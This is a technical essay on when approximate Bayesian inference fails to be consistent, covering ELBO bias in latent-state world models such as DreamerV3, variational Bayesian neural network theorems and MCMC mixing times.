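DreamerV3 does not use the plain ELBO. It gives the second term a weight of 1 when training the transition network but only 0.1 when training the encoder, and it ignores the term when it is below 1 nat. If the encoder is almost certain of the latent state, the term therefore stops correcting the transition network once that network gives the state a probability above about 37%, or e^(−1). Hafner and colleagues chose these settings to make training stable across many tasks. The theory below concerns the plain ELBO, so it applies only loosely to DreamerV3, but these changes would not restore consistency.

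### A penalty that moves the optimum

Let θ stand for the theory and q for the approximate distribution over all the latent states. For a given dataset,

ELBO(θ, q) = log P(data | θ) − KL(q||exact posterior over the states, given θ)

Suppose we choose the best available q for each θ and divide by n. For a stable process, the result approaches

ℓ(θ) − g(θ)

as n grows, where ℓ(θ) is the average log likelihood per observation and g(θ) is the average KL error per observation. The true theory θ* maximises ℓ, so the slope of ℓ is zero there. The slope of the whole expression at θ* is then −g′(θ*). Unless this is also zero, the ELBO has its maximum somewhere else. When the displacement is small, it is roughly

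−g′(θ*) / |ℓ″(θ*)|

This expression does not contain n, so with more data the estimate converges to the wrong value. A distribution over theories would also concentrate on that value.

Errors in the ELBO do harm when they are larger for some theories than for others. A constant error would be harmless, however large, because it would lower every theory's ELBO equally. *A Note on the Accuracy of Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (2021) proves that the estimates are consistent if the error per observation goes to zero, a condition that is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

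We can calculate the displacement exactly in a small example. A hidden quantity z follows

z_t = a × z_(t−1) + state noise

and we observe x_t = z_t + observation noise. Both noises are normal with known variances, s² for the state and r for the observations. Only a, which measures how strongly the state persists, is unknown. Its true value is 0.9. We use mean-field inference for the states.

For any given a, the exact posterior over the states is normal, with correlations between neighbouring states that mean-field ignores. For a long sequence, the best mean-field approximation has a KL error per observation of

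g(a) = ½ log [2 / (1 + √(1 − ρ²))], where ρ = 2a / (1 + a² + s²/r)

The error is zero at a = 0, where the states really are independent, and it rises as a approaches 1. The ELBO therefore favours theories with less persistence than the true one. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the observations are:

| Observation noise variance ÷ state noise variance | Error per observation at the truth (nats) | Value of a that maximises the ELBO |
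|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the learned theory has almost no memory, although the true state keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. The exact log likelihood is higher for the true theory than for a memoryless one (a = 0), by 0.12 nats per observation. But the ELBO subtracts a penalty of 0.20 nats per observation from the true theory and none from the memoryless one. After 1,000 observations, the true theory is typically ahead by about 120 nats on the exact log likelihood but behind by about 82 on the ELBO. Both margins grow in proportion to the number of observations.

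The formula also gives the direction of the bias for the other parameters. A smaller a, a larger state noise or a smaller observation noise reduces the penalty, so if we learn one of them while knowing the others, its estimate will tend to shift in that direction. The learned world is less persistent and more random than the real one, and the model gives too much weight to its observations. When we learn several parameters together, these shifts interact, so their directions are harder to predict.

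This example is a linear state space model. For models of this class, Wang and Titterington (2004) proved in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations* that neither the mean-field estimator nor the variational Bayes estimator is always consistent, though the mean-field estimator is consistent when the noise variances are small enough. *Structured Variational Inference in Bayesian State-Space Models* describes this as a failure to estimate the emission parameter, which links the hidden state to the observations, so the bias isn't confined to the dynamics.

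Turner, Berkes and Sahani also repeatedly fit independent normal distributions to a correlated one, as we did here, when they analyze bias in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*. Surprisingly, such analyses show that a richer family can make the bias worse. A richer family lowers g everywhere, but the bias depends on the slope of g at the true parameters, and that slope may become steeper. In some time-series models, mean-field estimates are less biased than those from a family that keeps part of the dependence between states.

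### Models where the penalty disappears

Some models with hidden variables avoid this problem. The penalty vanishes if, for each fixed theory, the family contains the exact posterior over the hidden variables. Mixture models meet this condition because, once we fix the curves and their proportions, the label of one observation carries no information about the label of another, so separate label probabilities for each observation are exact. Treating the theory as independent of the labels still causes some error, but in a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the total error stays roughly constant as n grows.

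The penalty also fades if the data about each hidden variable keep accumulating. This can happen in two of the models for which Wang and Blei prove consistency. In a network with hidden communities, each person's community affects their links to everyone else. As the network grows, the communities become almost certain, and a product of near-certain distributions, one per person, approximates their posterior very well. In a regression with group effects, such as one for infection counts from many hospitals, each hospital has its own hidden effect. With m counts per hospital, the posterior for that effect is close to normal, and the best normal approximation has a KL error of order 1/m. This error goes to zero as the number of counts at each hospital grows, but adding hospitals with only a few counts each does not remove it.

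In most world models, the hidden state at one moment mainly affects the observations around it. A longer recording therefore adds new states without making the old ones much more certain, and the error per observation stays the same.

### Encoders that do not receive the future

The encoder in DreamerV3 improves on mean-field inference by taking earlier latent states into account. But it does not receive later observations, which often reveal what the state must have been, whereas the exact posterior over the states uses the whole sequence. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, by Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), calls the resulting error the conditioning gap.

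The correct belief for an encoder that receives only past observations is the average of the posteriors that different futures would produce. Bayer and colleagues show that the optimal encoder under the ELBO instead averages the logarithms of those posteriors, which amounts to multiplying the posteriors together and rescaling. It therefore gives very little probability to any state that is implausible under even one likely future.

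Suppose two futures are equally likely, and the posterior for some position is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −3 given the first future or +3 given the second. The correct belief before the future arrives has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The optimal encoder that ignores the future outputs a single peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This concentrates probability around a position that is unlikely under both futures, and the KL error is 4.5 nats in either case. A more flexible family would not help, because no other distribution that ignores the future does better.

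The learned generative model becomes less accurate as well. Bayer and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the encoder receives no input. The observation is x = a × z plus noise of variance 0.1, the latent z has variance 1, and the true a is √0.9, which gives x a variance of 1. They report that the best shared distribution over z has variance 1/(1 + 100a²), but for this noise level it should be 1/(1 + 10a²). With the corrected value, the average ELBO is a constant minus ½ log(1 + 10a²), which is largest at a = 0. The trained model would not use the latent variable and would predict a variance of 0.1 for observations whose real variance is 1. This supports their conclusion that the ELBO and the likelihood are maximised by different models.

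They then compared trained networks on three datasets, choosing cases where the future is informative:

- Their first dataset contains drone flights, where the model observed only positions and had to infer the rest of the motion. An encoder with access to the whole sequence reached a test ELBO of 2.41. One that received the first seven observations at the start, but otherwise only the past, reached 2.13.
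- For handwritten digits, the model received each image one row at a time. Access to all the rows raised the ELBO from −98.99 to −88.45, or about 10.5 nats per image.
- On traffic speeds from one motorway sensor, the test ELBO was −2.97 without future observations, −2.75 with the first seven available at the start and −2.78 with the whole day. Most of the benefit here came from a better estimate of the initial state.

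A higher ELBO could come from a smaller inference error in the encoder rather than a better theory. Two of the tests avoid this problem. For the drones, Bayer and colleagues discarded the encoders and inferred the current state with a particle filter, which represents a belief by a weighted cloud of samples. Predictions from the model trained with the whole sequence were still more concentrated around the true positions. For the digits, they generated 10,000 images from each model and labeled them with a classifier. The real digits are almost evenly distributed, with a KL divergence of 0.002 from uniform. The divergence was 0.015 for the model trained with all the rows and 0.098 for the other model, so the other model had learned the wrong digit frequencies.

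Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examine the encoder design used in the Dreamer systems. In their example, someone is told that a box contains a hamster, believes it, and then sees a cat jump out. A person would conclude that the first claim was false. If the encoder cannot revise its earlier belief, the model can account for the cat only through its transition, so it learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

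A test of this used 1,000 sequences of 50 steps from a linear model with four hidden dimensions, whose true dynamics are known. Training with access to future observations recovered the correct state noise and estimated the transition matrix about ten times more accurately than training without them. Without future observations, the model greatly overestimated the state noise. When inference used future observations, replacing the exact formulas with a neural network made no difference, so the cause was the objective rather than the network. The analysis leaves out the deterministic memory that DreamerV3 also has, which may change the size of the effect in the full system.

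Bayer and colleagues identify two cases in which the conditioning gap is small because future observations add little: when the dynamics are deterministic, so the previous state already determines the next, and when the current observation reveals the whole state. They suspect that most popular control benchmarks fall into these cases. If so, good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence about inference in a world with hidden causes and real uncertainty.

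### The family and the encoder

Even an encoder with all the relevant data makes errors. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) splits these errors into two parts. A variational autoencoder is a similar model without time, in which an encoder infers a latent vector for each image and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The approximation gap is the KL error of the best distribution in the family for a given image. The amortization gap is the additional error from using one encoder for every image instead of optimising the distribution separately for each.

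To measure the two gaps, Cremer and colleagues estimated the log likelihood with expensive sampling methods, then optimised the approximate distribution for each image individually. With a family of independent normal distributions, the average errors on the training images were:

| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
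| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These are errors per image, so the total grows with the size of the dataset. For the photographs, the shared encoder caused more than two thirds of the error. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but larger encoders also overfitted, which made inference on new images worse.

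The approximation gap may look small because the decoder has adapted to the family, as the argument about g(θ) predicts. Cremer and colleagues trained a second model of the digits with a much more flexible family. When they fitted independent normal distributions to its exact posteriors, the error was 24.6 nats, compared with 1.43 for the model trained with those distributions. Training with independent normals had favoured a model whose posteriors were easy to approximate. This lowered the log likelihood by less than 1 nat per image, so a model can fit the data well overall even when the inference method has shaped its latent structure.

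### What would restore consistency

A richer family restores consistency if it contains the exact posterior over the states for every theory. In our example, the family of joint normal distributions over all the states would do this, and the estimate of a would converge to 0.9. With a neural decoder, the exact posterior is rarely normal, so flexible families reduce the error without removing it. In one of Cremer and colleagues' experiments with a fixed decoder, a flexible family lowered the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats.

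Approximate inference may also need to keep the dependence between the states and the theory. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema studies models whose transition function has a Gaussian process prior, and proves that treating this function as independent of the states causes excessive bias in the estimated state noise. Assuming independence does little harm in a model with a few fixed parameters, but it can do significant harm when the theory is an unknown function.

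Another option is to train with a tighter bound. The importance-weighted bound draws k samples from the encoder's distribution and takes the logarithm of their average importance weight, whereas a plain ELBO averages the logarithms of the weights. The bound approaches the log likelihood as k goes to infinity, but for any fixed k some error per observation generally remains, so k would have to grow with the data to guarantee consistency. This takes a lot of computation for long sequences, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the length unless the algorithm regularly discards poor samples and duplicates good ones, as a particle filter does.

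Giving the encoder the whole sequence closes the conditioning gap but leaves the approximation and amortization gaps. An agent also has to act before the future arrives, so the model needs a separate way to compute beliefs from the past alone. In a linear model with normal noise, Kalman filtering computes these beliefs exactly, and Kalman smoothing does the same for beliefs based on the whole sequence. Becker and Neumann embed such a model inside a neural network, and *KalMamba* (2024) develops a faster version that processes time steps in parallel. The inference is exact only for a simplified linear model of each sequence, so neither system has a consistency guarantee for its neural parts.

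The most direct solution is to integrate over the states accurately for each candidate theory instead of approximating them. In the comparisons in *A Note on the Accuracy of Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, methods that do this estimate the fixed parameters more accurately than methods that approximate the states. The differences in predictive accuracy are often small, however, so a model can forecast well even when its parameters are wrong.

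An agent's reward can be even more misleading about the quality of its model's dynamics. When Becker and Neumann gave a Dreamer-type encoder access to future observations during training, the agents performed worse. They suggest that the exaggerated state noise had kept the agents from making overconfident predictions in unfamiliar situations. Adding explicit uncertainty about the weights to that design did not restore performance. Their redesigned model, which combines such uncertainty with Kalman smoothing, matched the original on standard tasks and outperformed it when they hid objects from view, removed observations or combined sensors running at different speeds. Reward on the standard tasks alone would not have shown which model had the better dynamics.

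## Variational posteriors over the weights of a neural network

The latent-state models above end training with one setting of the weights, so their predictions leave out any uncertainty about the dynamics. A Bayesian neural network instead puts a prior on the weights and keeps a posterior over them. Each setting θ is a theory and defines a function f_θ. In the standard regression problem, an observation y at input x equals f_θ(x) plus normal noise.

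Different weights can produce the same function. Hidden units can swap places without changing it, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent orderings. Most of the networks below use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the function unchanged. Consistency theorems for networks therefore measure the distance between f_θ and the true function f₀ instead of the distance between weights, usually as the squared difference averaged over the inputs that occur in the data.

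Mean-field inference usually gives each weight its own normal distribution. If the 100! copies of a solution are well separated, the approximation can cover only one of them, which creates a KL error of log 100!, or 364 nats. This error stays the same as data accumulate, and the missing copies make the same predictions, so it is harmless, unlike the errors that arise within a single copy.

### When the learned function converges to the truth

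The number of inputs d and the smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives f₀ has, limit how fast any method can learn f₀. The best squared error a method can guarantee for all such functions shrinks at the minimax rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With 100 inputs and β = 2, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data. Networks do better when f₀ is built from simpler pieces. If each piece depends on only two variables, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

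Zhang and Gao showed that a variational family needs only one member that is close to the truth and not too far from the prior. For a neural network, this means some setting of the weights must approximate f₀ well, and the prior must not make that setting too improbable. Five works meet this requirement with different priors.

*Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2019) uses a spike-and-slab prior, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The remaining S weights, where S is fixed, are in random positions and take values drawn uniformly from a bounded range. The paper bounds the expected squared error of the tempered variational posterior by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the error of the best network with S nonzero weights, and the second is roughly proportional to S × depth / n.

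The constants make this bound quite loose. Suppose f₀ is a network with ten inputs, ten layers of width 100 and 1,000 nonzero weights, none larger than 2. With α = 0.5, noise variance 1 and a million observations, the bound on the squared error is about 0.98, nearly as large as the noise variance. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 100 million observations.

Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, remove the need to choose S in advance. Their prior includes each weight independently with a small probability, and they analyze the ordinary posterior rather than a tempered one. Their training algorithm replaces the on-off choices with continuous approximations to allow gradient methods. Their theorem covers the exact optimum of the original problem, not the output of this algorithm.

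Bhattacharya and Maiti (2020), in *Statistical Foundation of Variational Bayes Neural Networks*, study the version closest to common practice, with normal priors and independent normal approximations. They prove that the KL error grows more slowly than n^(1−δ), and that the variational posterior's mass on functions outside any fixed neighbourhood of the truth shrinks faster than n^(−δ). The exact posterior's mass there shrinks exponentially in n^δ. With δ = 0.4 and a million observations, n^(−δ) is 0.4%, while e^(−n^δ) is about 10^(−109). The inequality for Q(A) predicts this pattern.

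Ohn and Lin (2021), in *Adaptive variational Bayes*, fit a separate variational posterior for each depth and width on a list. They then mix the results, weighting each by its prior probability times e^ELBO. The root-mean-square error is at most of the order of

approximation error + depth × width × √(log n / n)

for the best architecture on the list. The second term goes to zero only if depth × width grows more slowly than √(n / log n), and such a network has fewer weights than there are observations. Fitting every architecture is expensive, and *Early-stopped aggregation* (2026) continues the search for adaptive methods that need less computation.

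Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, use a prior that makes almost every weight tiny but has heavy tails, so a few weights can be large. They need neither exact zeros nor a choice among architectures. The result holds for networks with more weights than observations, and the method does not require knowing how smooth f₀ is or how many variables each piece depends on.

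| Work | Assumed truth | Depth and width | Prior on the weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chérief-Abdellatif | Smoothness β below d | Depth about log n, width about n^(d/(2β+d)) / log n | S nonzero weights, uniform | Minimax rate up to log² n, tempered posterior |
| Bai and colleagues | Smooth function, in their main example | Depth log n, width n / log n | Each weight zero or normal | Minimax rate up to log factors |
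| Bhattacharya and Maiti | Any function that networks with moderate weights approximate fast enough | One hidden layer, width n^a with a < 1 | Normal | Mass on wrong functions below n^(−δ), for δ < 1 − a |
| Ohn and Lin | Smooth, or built from smooth pieces | Mixture over a list | Uniform, on a range that can grow with n | Minimax rate, up to log factors |
| Castillo and Egels | Built from smooth pieces with few variables each | Depth slightly above log n, width √n or any larger power of n | Heavy-tailed, with a tiny scale | Minimax rate up to log factors, tempered posterior |

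All five theorems concern the global optimum of the ELBO, which nobody can guarantee to find for a neural network. Chérief-Abdellatif also calculates how missing the optimum affects the error bound. With α = 0.5 and noise variance 1, the bound on the squared error rises by 0.08 for every 0.01 nats per observation by which training falls short of the best ELBO. The work assumes no particular algorithm and does not establish whether any algorithm makes the shortfall small. The theorems also assume independent observations, so they do not cover a network that learns the dynamics of hidden states.

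### Very wide networks ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to the prior's predictions as the network's width M goes to infinity, as if there were no data. The exact posterior instead approaches the posterior of a Gaussian process, which fits the data. They assume normal noise, a standard normal prior on every weight, and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), such as tanh. They also divide each layer's input by the square root of the number of units feeding into it, so that the prior over functions stays stable as the network grows.

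We can see why in a network with one hidden layer, where the output is

f(x) = (1/√M) × sum over units of w_i φ(a_i)

and a_i is the input to unit i. Under mean-field inference, w_i and a_i are independent, so the average of w_i φ(a_i) is the average of w_i times the average of φ(a_i). Both averages are zero under the prior, so both must move away from zero. Suppose we shift each by about μ. Each of the M units then contributes about μ²/√M to f(x), for a total of √M μ², while the KL divergence from the prior is of order M μ². Moving the prediction by an amount m therefore takes μ² = m/√M and costs about √M × m nats.

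The exact posterior can leave all these averages at zero and instead correlate each w_i with φ(a_i), which a mean-field posterior cannot do. A correlation of order m/√M in each unit is enough to move the prediction by m. Each small correlation adds about half its square to the KL divergence, so the total is of order m² regardless of the network's width.

The bound that Coker and colleagues prove for one hidden layer agrees with this estimate. For inputs of typical size, moving the average prediction by 1 requires a KL divergence from the prior of at least 106 nats at a width of 10,000 and about 1,060 nats at a width of a million. A fixed dataset limits the possible gain in log likelihood, so beyond some width, fitting the data would add more to the KL divergence than to the log likelihood.

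In their experiments, the effect appears at much smaller widths than the theorem requires. With two observations, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of a trained tanh network stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width exceeded 1,000. On two real datasets and several synthetic ones, the test error of tanh networks rose with width.

The result does not extend to ReLU networks in general. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that a mean-field ReLU network still fits at a width of about four million. On other datasets, wider ReLU networks also tended to fit worse, but it is unclear whether they were returning to the prior. Coker and colleagues also mention Trippe and Turner's earlier work on a related problem called over-pruning, in which the optimiser sets the outgoing weights of many units to zero so that their incoming weights can return to the prior. It prunes more units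 as the network gets larger.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Mean-field inference can also fit the data well and still be overconfident where there are no data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of the prediction is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two such inputs, each in a cluster of data, it can't exceed about 0.14 at these points in the gap, however far apart the clusters are. The theorem holds for every mean-field normal distribution over the weights, so a better optimiser or a different prior would not remove this limit.

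The main part of the proof is short. For fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output is

sum over units of [variance of the outgoing weight × (activation)²] + variance of the bias

As the input moves along a line, each squared activation is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. This function is convex, and so is a sum of such functions, which means the sum can't rise between two points above its larger value at those points. Correlations between outgoing weights would add negative terms that could keep the variance low at both clusters and high in the middle, but mean-field sets those correlations to zero. Foong and colleagues separately bound the remaining variance, which comes from the first layer.

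They also trained a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, and the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. The mean-field network's predictions were as certain in the gap as at the clusters.

With two hidden layers, this limit disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that such networks can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as we like. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that a deep network with independent weights can produce much the same distribution over functions as a shallower network with correlated ones. Multiplying weights along a path can create correlations. If a, b and c are independent weights, the products ab and ac are generally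 correlated because they share the factor a. Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and in large ones by comparing independent weights with correlated ones, and they conclude that adding depth is a practical alternative to modelling the correlations.

A good distribution in the family is useful only if maximising the ELBO selects it. In Foong and colleagues' experiments with deeper networks, variational inference could still leave out the uncertainty between clusters. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a counterexample with three layers of 100 units, where mean-field inference gave substantial uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Because that experiment tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, it shows that a tuned objective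 can find some of the missing uncertainty, but not that the plain ELBO does. The result of Coker and colleagues also holds at any fixed depth, so depth alone won't solve the problem for a sufficiently wide network.

None of this contradicts the consistency theorems, because they concern error averaged over the inputs that occur in the data, and a network's predictions in the gap don't affect that average. A mean-field posterior could converge at the best possible rate and still be badly overconfident in the gap. For a world model, the gaps include actions that nobody has tried.

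### Width, priors and the size of today's networks

The consistency and failure theorems for normal priors cover very different widths. With one hidden layer, Bhattacharya and Maiti require the width M to grow more slowly than the number of observations n. They also do not divide the output by √M, so their prior over functions spreads out as the network widens. Coker and colleagues show that the mean and variance of the predictions return to the prior when M grows faster than n², or n^(L+1) with L hidden layers. For one hidden layer and 10,000 observations, the consistency theorem covers widths well below 10,000 and the failure theorem covers widths well above 100 million, so neither applies in between.

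However, factors other than width also matter. Castillo and Egels allow the width to be any power of n from √n upwards, including n³, but that width would guarantee failure in a network with one hidden layer, an odd activation function and a standard normal prior.

The weights that the network does not need explain this result. Under the heavy-tailed prior, these weights can keep their prior distribution without adding to the KL divergence, and they are so small that they barely affect the function. The spike-and-slab priors have the same effect because they set these weights to zero. Under a standard normal prior, weights that keep their prior distribution add noise to the function, and concentrating them near zero increases the KL divergence.

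Castillo and Egels' theorem requires a prior with an extremely small scale. For 1,000 observations, the typical weight under the prior is below 10^(−20). A weight near 1 then has a negative log-probability of about 140 nats under a heavy-tailed prior with three degrees of freedom, compared with about 10^41 nats under a normal prior of the same scale. For a million observations, the scale falls below 10^(−82), which is far too small for the single-precision numbers often used in training to represent. The variational theorem does not cover their more flexible choice of scales, which allows larger values for some weights. Ohn and Lin note that most practitioners use standard normal priors, which their theorem does not cover. The proof needs some weights to grow with n, and a standard normal prior makes such weights too improbable.

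To see roughly which regime today's networks are in, we can count weights and observations. Under a standard normal prior, narrowing the distribution of one weight to a standard deviation of 1/√n costs about ½ log n nats. If a network needs this precision in every weight, the total cost per observation is

(number of weights / n) × ½ log n

This has to be small compared with what the average observation adds to the log likelihood. The table applies the formula to ResNet-50, an image classifier usually trained on about 1.28 million labelled photographs, and to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and the smallest model in Meta's first Llama 3 release in 2024. Bai and colleagues put ResNet-50's size at about 95 megabytes, or roughly 24 million weights at four bytes each. For the language models, one observation is one token, which is a word or part of a word.

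| Network | Weights | Observations | Observations per weight | Cost per observation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 1.28 million | 0.05 | 130 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.008 |

A perfect prediction of one of 1,000 image labels improves on guessing by only 6.9 nats, so ResNet-50 could never offset a penalty of 130 nats per image. GPT-3 is near the borderline, because the most it can gain over guessing among its roughly 50,000 tokens is 10.8 nats per token. Llama 3 has ample data by this measure. All three networks are far from the regime where Coker and colleagues prove failure, because their layer widths are much smaller than their dataset sizes. But they don't satisfy the conditions of the positive theorems either, because successive tokens are not independent and the proofs cover plain fully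 connected networks, not convolutional networks or transformers.

A world model's gain in predictive accuracy could be larger or smaller than the penalty on its weights. For a model with ten million weights and 100,000 steps of experience, the penalty would be nearly 580 nats per step. Predicting an image can improve the log-likelihood by hundreds of nats or more, which might outweigh the penalty, but the gain from predicting a handful of sensor readings would be too small.

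People who train large variational networks often reduce the weight of the KL term. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may undo the excessive pull towards the prior, and they cite 2019 work by Osawa and colleagues in which reducing the weight improved performance. Chérief-Abdellatif describes the same work as matching the performance of standard training. For ResNet-50, a weight of 0.05 would reduce the weighted KL term to about 6.6 nats per image.

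Giving the KL term a weight below 1 amounts to raising the likelihood to a power above 1, whereas the theorems use a power below 1. In a smooth model, a KL weight of 0.05 divides the posterior variance by about 20. The network can fit the data again, but its uncertainty estimates no longer match those of the Bayesian posterior.

### Fewer effective parameters than weights

The estimate assumes that every weight must be precise, which is usually too pessimistic because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Statisticians call a model singular if its log likelihood is flat in some directions around the truth, so that no normal distribution describes the posterior over the weights even with unlimited data. The variational Bernstein–von Mises theorem of Wang and Blei therefore does not apply to the weights of a singular network.

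In Sumio Watanabe's general theory of singular models, the log evidence falls below the log likelihood of the truth by λ log n plus smaller terms when the sample size n is large. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller, so exact inference can penalize a network less than its number of weights would suggest. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer study bounds on the evidence of these models, including variational bounds, in *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020).

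The smallest example has two weights and computes f(x) = w₁ × w₂ × x. Suppose the true function is zero, the weights have standard normal priors, and the noise variance and the mean square of x are both 1. The network matches the true function wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so the exact posterior is shaped like a cross. Here λ is ½, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters.

We can calculate the mean-field approximation if we replace the log likelihood with its average over datasets. For 10,000 observations, the approximation is round and centred on the cross, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. This distribution over the weights is badly wrong, since the exact posterior probability that |w₁| > 0.5 is about 15% and the approximation puts it below one in a million. Yet the KL error is only 0.96 nats, rising to 1.3 nats for a million observations. The distribution over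 functions is also nearly right, as the standard deviation of the slope w₁w₂ is only 10% too large.

Mean-field does less well if we add the weights instead of multiplying them. Let f(x) = (w₁ + w₂) × x, with the same priors and the same true function. Every point on the line w₁ = −w₂ now gives the true function, and λ is again ½. But mean-field treats the weights as independent, so it can't spread along a diagonal line and has to give both weights a small variance. Its KL error is 4.3 nats for 10,000 observations and 6.6 for a million, and it overstates the variance of the slope by a factor of two.

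With k weights in the sum, the error is about ½ (k − 1) log n. This is almost the full penalty for making every weight precise, although the exact posterior incurs that penalty for only one parameter. For 1,000 weights and a million observations, the error is about 6,900 nats, which is harmless when averaged over the observations but would not be if k were comparable to n. Mean-field inference benefits from redundancy when single weights can vary freely, but not when several weights have to vary together. A wide network has both kinds of redundancy, so a small λ does not by itself make the mean-field error small.

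## What is left when a Markov chain is stopped early

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior over a network's weights as the number of steps T grows, so the remaining error depends on when we stop. A mean-field approximation, by contrast, stays wrong however long the optimiser runs, because its family of distributions doesn't include the exact posterior. With MCMC, the consistency guarantee still holds if T grows fast enough with the number of observations n, but in some models the necessary T is exponential in n.

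### Mixing time and spectral gap

The standard algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, is a random walk that proposes small changes and accepts or rejects each one by comparing posterior probabilities. If a move and its reverse are not equally likely to be proposed, the acceptance probability includes a correction. Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, apply the algorithm to theories that are subsets of p candidate causes. Each proposal adds a cause, removes one or swaps one for another.

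Let Q_T be the distribution of the chain's theory after T steps. By the definition of total variation, any set A of wrong theories satisfies

Q_T(A) ≤ posterior(A) + total variation between Q_T and the posterior

If both terms go to zero as n grows, the stopped chain finds the truth.

The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring the total variation distance below a chosen level from the worst possible start. If that level is 1/4, the error after k mixing times is at most 2^(−k), which is below 1% after seven mixing times and below one in a million after 20. Consistency therefore survives whenever T grows faster than the mixing time. A chain that mixes well can also get small probabilities right, which a variational approximation with an error of a few nats cannot guarantee. But if we estimate a theory's probability by counting visits, a one-in-a-million theory will usually not appear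 in 100,000 samples.

The mixing time depends on the spectral gap. The transition probabilities form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1, and the gap γ is the distance from 1 to the next eigenvalue. If the chain stays put at least half the time, the total variation after T steps is at most

½ × (1 − γ)^T / √(posterior probability of the starting theory)

With a gap γ of 0.01, reducing the error to 1% takes about 420 steps if the chain starts from a theory with posterior probability one half, and about 5,400 if it starts from one with probability e^(−100). Starting from an improbable theory therefore adds steps in proportion to the size of its log probability, which typically grows like n. A small gap is much more harmful, because the time is proportional to 1/γ. A small gap also makes successive samples similar, so with a gap of 0.01, 10,000 steps may provide only as much information as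 50 independent draws.

### Why more data can make the chain slower

Suppose the posterior has one peak at the truth and another at a false theory, and every path of small changes between them passes through theories that fit worse than the false one by D nats per observation. Over n observations, this difference in log likelihood adds up to nD nats, so a chain that starts at the false theory needs on the order of e^(nD) steps to reach the truth. Doubling the data therefore squares the number of steps. For D = 0.1, the chain needs about 22,000 steps at n = 100 and about 10^43 at n = 1,000, and a trillion steps are enough for only about 276 observations.

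As data accumulate, the exact posterior probability of the false theory shrinks exponentially, but the same data keep the chain from leaving that theory.

The estimate e^(nD) is a heuristic, because it considers the depth of the valley but not its width or the number of paths across it. Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors and failure of cold start*, give a rigorous version of the argument, which they describe as folklore. Let S be the region where the chain starts and W a valley that it cannot jump over. If we draw the starting theory from the posterior restricted to S, then

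P(the chain crosses W within k steps) ≤ k × posterior(W) / posterior(S)

Each step of the chain leaves the posterior unchanged, so the probability of being in W at any given step is at most posterior(W)/posterior(S). Summing this over k steps proves the bound. If the ratio is e^(−nD), the chain needs at least ½ e^(nD) steps to have an even chance of crossing, or about 11,000 in the example with 100 observations.

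This also happens in models that scientists use. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Mossel and Vigoda that a standard chain for reconstructing evolutionary trees takes exponentially longer to mix as data accumulate. Mossel and Vigoda generated their data from a mixture of two trees, so no single tree was true. Yang and colleagues also cite Woodard and Rosenthal's result that the mixing time of a sampler that searches DNA for recurring patterns grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

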